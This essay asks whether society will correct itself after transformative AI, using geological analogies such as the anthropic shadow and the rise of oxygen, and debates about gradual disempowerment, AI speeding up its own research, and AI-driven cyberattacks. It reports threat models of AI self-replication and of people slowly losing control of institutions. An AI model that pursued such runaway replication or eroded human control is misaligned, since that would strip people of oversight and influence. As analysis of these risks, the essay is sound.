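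Their main example is a giant volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of one in a given million years is *P* = 0.5, and the chance that humans or their ancestors survive it is *Q* = 0.1. Among 2,000 planets, 1,000 have the eruption and 100 of those keep their inhabitants. The other 1,000 planets have no eruption. Of the 1,100 planets with surviving observers, only 100 have an eruption in their past, a share of

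$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true chance is 1 in 2, so on average the survivors' records understate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in probabilities estimated from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Earth's largest craters are all old. "Anthropic Shadow" treats this as a possible sign of a selection effect, because we would not be here to observe a recent impact large enough to have prevented our evolution. But very large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even without this effect.

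Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the anthropic shadow is real and estimates that in most plausible cases it makes Earth's expected habitable future 10 to 100 times shorter. That would still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

### Jack and Jill

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. On this view, Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors' records tend to contain too few disasters, but they leave out that survival is more likely when disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel.

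The eruption example shows how. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. Compare a true rate of 1 in 2 per period with a true rate of 1 in 11:

| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
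| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who looks only at the middle row finds an anthropic shadow. With both pieces of evidence, the best estimate is the observed frequency, 1 in 11. Thomas compares the mistake of looking only at the middle row to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

This works only if survival counts as evidence, as it does under self-indication. Thomas argues that it should count, without relying on that rule. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there are no deadly eruptions. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions there are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that she knows. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another.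 So they should reach the same estimate of how often eruptions happen on Earth.

Jill's reasoning is convincing partly because she was always going to look at Earth. If she had searched the galaxy for a planet with ancient life, she would be like a researcher who studies only 100-year-olds to find out whether their diet is healthy. Thomas also uses that example, but argues that Jack's position need not be like it. Nobody chose Earth through a search, but observers could only have arisen somewhere that life had lasted. The disagreement is therefore over whether our evidence is that *this* planet survived or only that *some* planet did. Thomas thinks we should use this planet's ordinary chances of survival, and expects that step to be controversial.

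An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests the question with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, survive the first round, and must choose whether to keep the same gun for a second. A player who plans to keep it has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. In the comments, Jonas Moss argued that surviving the first round gives no information about the gun, but later withdrew the argument.

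That game has two kinds of gun, so it resembles the case where we know that planets differ. But keeping the gun is the better policy even if a million players all receive the same kind and don't know which. If the two kinds are equally likely, keeping the gun saves about 499,000 players on average, and switching saves about 1,000. For someone deciding what to do, this is a strong reason to count survival as evidence.

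Self-sampling can still favour higher risks. If the reference class includes everyone who will ever live, a long future makes it surprising to find ourselves so early. This is the *doomsday argument*, which, as the forum post points out, is separate from the issue of disasters missing from our past.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival

Some evidence would look much the same whichever rule is right. Laboratory measurements of how fast minerals dissolve don't depend on how lucky Earth has been. The temperature record that Arnscheidt and Rothman analysed is also fairly free of survivorship bias, since life could have survived the last 66 million years without the climate settling back so regularly. Both support the weathering thermostat more directly than the survival of life does.

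The record of small disasters is a reasonable guide to how often they happen. For an event whose true probability *P* is 0.5, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives an error of only 6 per cent if people would survive the event nine times in ten, but a factor of 5.5 if they would survive it one time in ten. Researchers can extrapolate from small events to large ones, although the largest may not follow the same pattern.

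Near misses are useful evidence but harder to interpret. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, though later archaeological finds have weakened that idea. The snowball glaciations show that Earth can freeze over, but not how often such a planet fails to thaw, because there would be no observers on a planet that stayed frozen.

Our survival doesn't bias the evidence from changes too recent to have killed us. For example, we would be here to measure how land and sea have responded to a century of carbon emissions even if that response later proved disastrous.

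Astronomers can also use evidence from beyond Earth. They can count asteroids with telescopes, whether or not any have hit Earth, and observe other galaxies to estimate how often stars explode. The Moon preserves craters better than Earth does, but few of them have precise dates and most of the large ones formed around 4 billion years ago. Mars seems to have had liquid water and lost it, and our existence didn't depend on its staying habitable. It shows that a habitable planet can become uninhabitable, but Mars is smaller than Earth and farther from the Sun, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens to planets like Earth.

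In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way round the bias for disasters that would destroy planets and stop new ones from forming nearby. If these were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average interval between disasters shorter than 2.5 billion years, with 95 per cent confidence. Thomas counts our survival directly as evidence and gets a lower limit of 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method doesn't work for climate disasters, because a frozen planet doesn't prevent others from forming later.

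The fairest evidence on whether incumbents survive is what happened to groups other than our own ancestors. Our ancestors came through every mass extinction, but we wouldn't exist if they hadn't. Humans could probably have evolved whether or not trilobites or ammonoids survived, so the fate of such groups is a less biased sample. Both died out, as did most species alive at the start of each of the five mass extinctions.

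## Who argues that civilization will absorb transformative AI, and on what grounds?

Some writers expect civilization to survive transformative AI because life has survived for so long. Others expect the same because they think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Still others use Earth's history as a warning and compare AI to the bacteria that filled the air with oxygen.

### Trusting the resilience of life

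The futurist John Smart (2026), president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, comes closest to saying that complex systems correct themselves. The argument runs:

1. Life's networks "have always been immortal (not individuals, not species)" and have grown more complex for 3.8 billion years.
2. Now and then life adds a much faster and more adaptable network. Genes came first, then complex cells, many-celled bodies, nervous systems, and human culture and technology.
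3. The older networks do not disappear. They settle into new relationships with the new one.
4. As the layers build up, life's development becomes "more stable and self-regulating".
5. AI is "just a new, natural, network layer of life".
6. People should therefore take comfort, and trust "the deep, adaptive resilience of life itself".

The first premise explicitly excludes individuals and species, so it can support persistence at most. The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, for which Smart gives no measurements. The largest known extinction came long after animals had evolved nervous systems.

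Smart also describes how the correction would work. People would keep the AI systems that serve them and retire the ones that don't, much as their ancestors domesticated animals. AIs would check other AIs for bias and deception, which Smart compares to an immune system. Large "top-down" AIs, run by companies and governments, would help stop personal AIs that act maliciously. If a top-down AI overreached, millions of personal AIs would resist it.

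For this to work, control must be widely spread. Smart's rule of thumb is that healthy complex systems have about 20 parts local control to one part central control. Smart cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the computing done by decentralised AI is growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the big central systems. At those rates the ratio between them quadruples every year, so if the two started equal, it would reach 20 to 1 in a little over two years. But computing power is a poor measure of independence, because a million personal AIs built on the same model could all have the same fault.

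Smart still advises people to take precautions in high-stakes decisions by consulting at least two competing AIs and pausing if the AIs disagree. Smart also accepts that the first generation of a technology often makes things worse.

A related argument is that danger itself makes civilizations stronger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records three chains from two speakers who make this argument. They say that a civilization that creates threats to its own existence faces a survival filter, that this pressure drives it to innovate and adapt, and that AI's greater intelligence then helps it solve the problems of survival. This may be true of the civilizations that get through the filter, but it doesn't show how many fail. The history of life on planets has the same gap, because planets that lost their life have no observers to report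 it.

Evolution can also suggest the opposite conclusion. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that every major capability of general intelligence carries a matching risk of extinction. An artificial general intelligence might repeat the pattern and reach dangerous capabilities much faster than humans did. The paper describes general intelligence as apparently the only biological strategy that endangers the species using it. Peter Ward's Medea hypothesis conflicts with that claim, because it holds that life in general tends to be self-destructive. The evidence is also thin, since humans are the only species with technology and have not died out.

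### Machines that need a cool planet

In the 2019 book *Novacene*, James Lovelock gave intelligent machines a motive for protecting life:

1. Machines will come to design and improve themselves, and will think far faster than people.
2. They will share the Earth with us and need it to stay cool, because an overheated ocean planet would be as hostile to them as to us.
3. Living things help to keep the planet cool.
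4. The machines will therefore want to help preserve living things.

Smart expects AI to be safe because he considers it part of life. Lovelock's argument assumes only that the machines will act in their own interest, and its main attraction is that it works even if they care nothing for living things.

The third premise comes from the Gaia hypothesis and shares its difficulties. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues simulated an Earth without life, and its climate stayed mild for billions of years. Even if life does cool the planet, machines that found another way to cool it, such as shading it from the Sun, would lose their reason to keep life going. Machines that did rely on life for cooling would need forests and plankton rather than people. Lovelock expected the machines to see humans roughly as humans see plants.

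### Slow change and stronger institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that would stand even if the Gaia hypothesis were false. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Those technologies transformed society, so "normal" does not mean minor. It means a tool that people can keep under control, as opposed to something like a separate species. Their argument is roughly this:

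1. AI changes society in stages. *Invention* produces new methods, *innovation* turns them into products, and *adoption* is the decision to use them. Every stage has its own speed limits.
2. The large economic and social effects will therefore take decades.
3. Throughout that time people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and controlling AI will make up more and more of what people do at work.
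4. Society can therefore manage AI without drastic intervention. Policy should aim to reduce uncertainty, and rely on resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks".

Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

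The argument depends on how fast AI spreads relative to how fast institutions can respond, much as power stations can follow a slow rise in demand but not a sudden one. If AI takes decades to spread, schools, courts and regulators have decades to respond. If it takes a year or two, they may respond in the right direction but too late. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* first disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that people can contain the risk by controlling AI without *alignment* (training AI to act in line with human values and expectations).

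The AI Futures Project produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still found enough agreement with three of its writers to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with them and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

The six describe one way an economy absorbs AI. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. In research, some other step becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. This no longer holds with what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Such AI would also be better than people at taking up new tasks, so displaced workers might have none to move to.

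All six agree that if strong AGI is built and deployed within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". They disagree about how likely that is. In November 2025 the three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon, because they think building it would require a long process of learning from the real world. They have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself by automating AI research.

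The joint essay states that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems must not have autonomous control of anything critical. It therefore does not support the idea that AI will become safe without deliberate effort. But it argues that using AI widely may help build resilience, because defenders can learn to use it against cyberattacks and similar threats.

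A year later Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on reform. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation called STABL and set out the thinking behind it:

1. AI is a transformative technology, and its capabilities will continue to improve quickly.
2. The speed of human and organisational change, more than those capabilities, will set the pace of its effects on society.
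3. Institutions are a source of stability in the meantime, but they need "serious reforms" to go on serving their purpose.
4. Highly capable models will remain widely available, so aligning them can be only one defence among several.
5. Resilience, "the most neglected component today", must therefore become central.

Smart wants people to trust a resilience that life already has. Kapoor and colleagues say that society has neglected its resilience and needs to build more, so their conclusion is as much a recommendation as a forecast. According to the original essay, keeping AI under control needed no drastic policy interventions, while the new one calls for "dramatic institutional change". These positions are compatible, because the first is about restraining AI and the second is about adapting to it, but the second would require institutions to do much more.

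Proponents of this position want to remove bottlenecks that also give society time to adjust. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know whether testing can become faster too. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but removing a bottleneck shortens that time as it brings the benefits of AI sooner. The plan therefore works only if resilience grows at least as quickly as the bottlenecks disappear, and their argument does not guarantee that it will.

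They do offer some evidence that AI is not yet automating its own research. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They agree that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where a computer or a person can easily check the answer, and they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, since one round can't show how long the gap will last.

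### AI as the new oxygen

In *The Virus*, a blog post, the novelist Hugh Howey turns the rise of oxygen into a forecast about AI:

1. A bacterium stumbled on a new way of living, and the oxygen it gave off killed most of the life that existed then.
2. It did so without any hostile intent, simply by multiplying.
3. AI agents add memory, access to the outside world and repeated revision to a language model. Sooner or later, some of the code they produce will happen to copy itself better than any code before it.
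4. That code will wipe out the present "electronic ecosystem", and people will have to build new networks in its ruins.

Howey calls this outcome "inevitable". What dies in the forecast is the network rather than humanity, though the cost may include lives.

The first premise is stated with far more certainty than the evidence for an oxygen holocaust allows. The comparison also mixes two kinds of harm, because oxygen poisoned other organisms, while Howey's code copies itself until it clogs the system. Howey's other example, DNA crowding out rival self-copying molecules, is a closer match. Neither example shows that the outcome is inevitable, and as far as biologists can tell, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved only once. The second premise is the most useful part because it shows that a runaway can happen without malice, whereas much of the worry about AI assumes malice.

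The same comparison ends quite differently in *Climate Change Is The Birth Of AI*, a blog essay written as a history from the far future. In it, machines are the cyanobacteria and carbon dioxide is their oxygen. Their emissions cause a mass extinction and nearly kill their human hosts. The machines eventually learn to consume less, and the planet comes back into balance. AI spreads to other stars while people live on quietly on Earth, "no longer central to the great story of life". This is more speculative fiction than argument, but it distinguishes between humans surviving the change and keeping their position in the world, which the word "absorb" does not.

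*The Great Oxygenation Event*, from the unsigned online guide You On AI, focuses on speed instead. It argues that oxygen rose over hundreds of millions of years, which gave organisms time to evolve defences, while AI is packing a comparable change into months and years. Society may therefore not have time to develop its own defences. In some models oxygen rose much faster, though bacteria would still have had many generations to adapt. The guide also likens the knitters whom power looms put out of work to the microbes that oxygen poisoned. The knitters could not thrive in the new conditions, but their grandchildren did.

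*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, offers a more hopeful argument from biology. Bacteria did not disappear when animals and plants evolved. Some kept their old ways of living, and others found new ones, for example in animal guts. If humans can keep a niche too, they might survive alongside machines, which do not need oxygen or food.

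But according to the piece, this probably won't happen by itself. Its example is two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people. The piece concludes that people should try to remain economically useful and work for their own survival, and that they should start early, because which animals happened to survive the first burst of animal evolution shaped everything that came later.

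### What 386 experts expect

Smart wrote the essay in response to a canvass by Elon University in North Carolina. The university invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 answered at least one question. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the results.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems? | 82% said within 10 years, 13% said in 20 to 30 years |
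| How much will AI then influence, guide or control? | 56% said most or nearly all human activities and decisions |
| How resilient will people be in the face of that change? | 45% said a little or not at all, about half said somewhat to very |
| Will people be satisfied with AI systems? | 33% said mostly satisfied, 31% mostly dissatisfied, 33% equally both |

The respondents were almost evenly divided on resilience, so the canvass doesn't support confident optimism or confident pessimism. It also can't show what experts in general think, because the sample was not random, fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

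The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, one of the optimists, argues from humanity's record. He predicts that the AI revolution will prove "once again" that people can rise to new challenges and overcome them. Most respondents thought that the old ways of coping, which depend on individual grit and on adapting after the event, would not be enough, and they wanted institutions to act first. Their view is closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues than to Smart's.

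"Resilient" is also an ambiguous word to use in a poll. Many respondents wrote that most people will passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. One expert could count that as successful adjustment and another as failure, and the percentages don't show how many took each view.

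## Which lessons from Earth history hold for AI?

Arguments from Earth's past to AI, whether hopeful or fearful, are difficult to make because a society is not made of rocks, seawater and microbes. A lesson from Earth history applies to AI only if it follows from the logic of feedback or inference and does not depend on facts specific to the planet.

One way to apply this test is to restate the lesson without mentioning a planet. "A fast disturbance can cross a threshold before a slow correction takes effect" passes because it depends only on the two speeds. The 10 million years or so that recovery takes depends on how fast new species evolve, so a lesson based on that figure fails.

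We can use logic to show that a lesson from Earth history holds for any system with a certain structure, but we need evidence about AI and society to show that they have that structure.

### One exception is enough

Complex systems do not always correct themselves. The rise of oxygen is a counterexample, because the air has not returned to its oxygen-free state in the last 2.2 billion years.

The best objection is that John Smart's case for trusting the resilience of life makes more sense as a claim about what usually happens, which one exception can't refute. But supporting that claim requires a count of cases and a reason to think the next case resembles them. Smart has about half a dozen transitions to count, all on one planet and all in a history that had to produce people for anyone to study it. Complexity is also a poor reason for grouping the cases together, because in the one-equation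 climate model, the planet's ability to flip depended on how steeply ice responded to temperature. For AI, the matching question is whether a failure tends to set off more failures or a response that contains them.

Someone could defend the claim that systems always correct themselves by counting whatever state follows a runaway event as the corrected one. No event could then refute the claim, but it would no longer be a reason to feel safe.

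The same reasoning counts against predictions of certain disaster, such as Hugh Howey's. The climate recovered after the Paleocene-Eocene warming, so large disturbances do not always end in a new state.

### The whole can outlast its parts

Any system that replaces its members can outlast them, so the survival of the system does not imply that its current members will survive. An orchestra, for example, can be 180 years old with none of its original players.

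One might object that civilization can't outlast people the way life outlasted trilobites, because a civilization seems to consist of people by definition. On this view, if civilization adapts to AI, people must have survived too.

This is a good objection to one scenario, in which humanity dies out and "civilization" carries on. It doesn't show that any particular people would be safe, since a civilization can flourish while some of its members lose their livelihoods or their lives. It also assumes that institutions will keep needing people. Institutions need people now because people do most of the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars, but AI could change that.

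### If institutions stop needing people

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and coworkers described how people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power, a process they called *gradual disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) summarises the account before criticising it. In that summary, AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another, and they replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material transforms culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs and voters cannot influence. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

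A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. This is a negative feedback, in the sense used for planets. It weakens if machines produce the revenue, because the government then loses less revenue by neglecting people and has less reason to correct the problem.

Suppose new harms add one unit of damage a year, and institutions repair damage at a rate of 50 per cent a year. The damage settles at two units. If the repair rate falls to 10 per cent as institutions come to depend less on people, the damage settles at ten units, and recovery from any single harm takes five times as long. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a society could get into trouble even if new harms add no more damage each year than before.

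A forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. They will understand it much better once it begins, and powerful AI can help them unless it is severely misaligned. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might not become apparent until it was too late to respond. This reply is strong as long as people keep the power to respond. If the repair rate declines, people who wait will learn more about the problem but become less able to act on what they learn, and nobody knows when that loss would outweigh the gain.

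The post also argues that people who keep most of the wealth will keep most of the influence, because even if AI produces nearly everything people watch and read, those with money will decide what succeeds. It adds that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose things that help them flourish will gain it. This is a negative feedback, but it works by sorting people and does little for those who were exploited. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expects economic power to become much more concentrated among humans, so most people could lose influence even if humanity as a whole did not. Those who own wealth on paper may also lose control of it, much as the British government does a great deal in the King's name that the King does not decide.

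The post's boldest reply is that human control is not always worth keeping. Human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. On this view, institutions could serve people even if they no longer depended on them. This argument depends on solving alignment, which both sides of the "normal technology" debate describe as unsolved.

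Jedlička instead objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedbacks that make the risk worse. People would notice what was happening, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for protection from AI. Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, because the European Union, with its stronger social security, may absorb job losses more easily, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly.

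This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which society slides towards disaster without opposition. But Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and that need would disappear. Kulveit and coworkers also expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolt. More encouragingly, Jedlička observes that many of the threatened workers are now highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Their resistance would be most effective early, while employers still depend on them.

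### Corrections have to outrun the harm

Even a steady correction can fall behind if the harm keeps growing. Suppose the harm that arrives each year grows at a rate *g*, and institutions repair accumulated damage at a rate *r*. Once the growth has gone on for some time, the share of the damage that they prevent from accumulating is

$$\frac{r}{g + r}$$

| New harm doubles every | Share removed if *r* = 0.5 a year | Share removed if *r* = 1 a year |
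|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 85% | 92% |
| 4 years | 74% | 85% |
| 1 year | 42% | 59% |
| 6 months | 27% | 42% |

Repair at a fixed rate can make a growing problem smaller, but it can't stop the growth. In every row, the remaining damage still doubles as fast as the harm.

One objection is that neither rate is fixed. Harm grows more slowly as less remains to be damaged, and defenders can use AI to raise *r*. The evidence about AI is mixed on whether they will raise it fast enough.

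Some of that evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into a useful assistant. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

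The jump may be partly catch-up. A commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this account, the company then fixed the problem and made two years of ordinary research progress at once. A burst like that would not continue at the same pace.

Evidence from a rival company, Anthropic, is harder to explain this way. As summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. This kind of positive feedback could make *g* itself increase. But outsiders can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in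 October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Faster progress in a laboratory also does not necessarily mean faster harm. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects on society, and a hospital does not reorganise seven times as fast because pretraining loss is falling faster. Progress measured in pretraining loss cannot be directly compared with the time a legislature takes to pass a law.

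Cybersecurity allows a more direct comparison, because attackers and defenders work on the same flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has seen many more attacks by people using AI agents since September 2026. These agents search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, their activity is easy to detect for now, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen.

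So an effective correction already exists, but many organisations had years to apply it and did not. The agency warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company that takes a month to fix a flaw used to be fast enough, but is too slow against attackers who use AI. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. If those defences mature, the balance could shift back.

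### Slack can hide a threshold

On the early Earth, iron and other materials that consumed oxygen kept it scarce while the balance between its production and consumption slowly shifted. Similarly, someone with £100,000 in savings who overspends by £5,000 a year can live the same way for 20 years, with no outward sign that the money is running out.

In cybersecurity, the buffer was attackers' limited time. Organisations could leave old flaws in their systems because few people had the patience to look for them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover, and NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* tells organisations to prepare for a wave of repairs to fix decades of neglected software.

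Another buffer is people's ability to take over when a machine fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe how AI is becoming essential to running energy grids, transport and communications. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI replaces human labour. AI also needs electricity, and the grid increasingly needs AI, so a failure in one could disable what engineers would use to repair the other. Each year without a failure makes it easier to argue that the remaining human operators are an unnecessary expense. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which small disruptions weaken a system's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe.

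Calm alone is not reassuring, because it looks the same whether a buffer is full or nearly empty. But if trouble and calm both count as signs of danger, no observation could be reassuring. Measuring the buffer avoids this problem. A company can count its unrepaired machines, and a grid operator can switch off the AI during a drill and time how long the staff take to restore control. If they are as quick every year, there is much less reason to worry about hidden decline.

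### A record that only survivors can keep

The optimists in Elon University's survey point out that people have adapted to every previous technology. As with planets, only survivors can keep such a record, so it tends to contain too few of the worst disasters. The best objection is again Teruji Thomas's, that survival itself is evidence of low risk and makes up for the missing cases.

For AI, this dispute matters less than the shortness of the record. If AI had carried a 10 per cent risk of ending civilization in each of the four years since chatbots came into wide use, the chance of surviving all four would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Four years of survival are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, even if they count in full. Earlier technologies have a longer record, but most of them could not have killed everyone. Disasters that left plenty of witnesses, such as financial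 crises and collapsed governments, provide less biased evidence of how well institutions correct themselves.

### What does not carry over

Earth has had five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, a rate of roughly one in a million per century. That rate can't be used to estimate the chance of an AI disaster. A past rate helps predict future events only if the same process, or a very similar one, is still causing them, and eruptions and asteroids have nothing to do with how companies build AI. So neither the rarity of mass extinctions nor the severity of the end-Permian extinction is a reason to be more or less worried about AI.

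Geological timescales don't apply to AI for a similar reason. Weathering takes hundreds of thousands of years because of the chemistry of minerals, whereas a parliament can change a law in a week or neglect it for a century. In the formula *r*/(*g* + *r*), doubling both rates leaves the answer unchanged, so only the speed of the correction relative to the harm matters. The five million hot years after the end-Permian extinction therefore don't imply that societies recover slowly. The slow rise of oxygen doesn't show that AI is moving too fast either, because the fair comparison is with the speed of human adaptation, which can't be measured from the geological record.

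The oxygen story is a single case, so it also can't establish that a more powerful newcomer must displace those already there, only that it can. The older microbes lost the sea surface, perhaps partly because of competition for phosphate, but they survived elsewhere. Whether AI systems will compete with people for something equally scarce, such as land, electricity or paid work, depends on how people build and use them.

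Finally, oxygen eventually made animals possible, and some writers use later benefits like this to make present losses look acceptable. But nobody chose to release the oxygen, so no one owed the microbes anything, whereas people are choosing to build AI, and some of those it harms have no say. Societies may be right to accept changes that hurt a few and help many, but if the gains are larger than the losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They may still owe that compensation even if the losers' grandchildren prosper.

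### People can see trouble coming

People can react to a forecast, whereas cyanobacteria could react to oxygen only once it had reached them. A correction that starts before the harm can be slow and still take effect in time. People can also redesign the system, as the builders of self-righting lifeboats did. These abilities are the strongest reason to expect a society to correct itself better than a planet does.

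The people who build AI are trying to apply these lessons. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss record to help developers agree on safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Because the limits would be based on capability, companies would not have to wait for damage before acting.

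It also has weaknesses. Kaplan points out that the loss figure does not depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become considerably more capable without its loss changing. Companies would also be enforcing the limits on themselves, and a company that kept to them could lose ground to competitors that did not, much as plankton that spend resources on steadying the climate lose ground to neighbours that don't.

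Foresight also requires information, which competition gives developers a reason to withhold. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove material that could speed up other developers. Openness might therefore help people foresee a danger but also make it arrive sooner by helping rivals.

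People may race towards a danger even when they understand it, and unlike microbes, they have legislatures that can repeal safeguards. Jedlička recalls that the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, drew more money into science with military uses. Pendleton and colleagues write that in the United States today, leading AI companies have called for slowing their own development, but there is also a reflex against regulation and a widespread desire to secure the country's technological dominance.

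Expecting trouble can even cause it. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Only creatures with foresight can start a runaway this way. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI could similarly disrupt society before any such system exists, and calls the result a "social singularity".

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, with ordinary problems such as inequality. This is a good reason to prefer precautions that people can undo, but a weaker reason to wait, because delay can be as hard to undo as drastic measures.

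Early choices often last. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and Jedlička notes that the Union's victory did much to decide which became standard. After that, changing the gauge would have meant rebuilding the network. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI in critical infrastructure to become similarly hard to change, because repairs that are affordable now will be prohibitively expensive once the systems are built around it.
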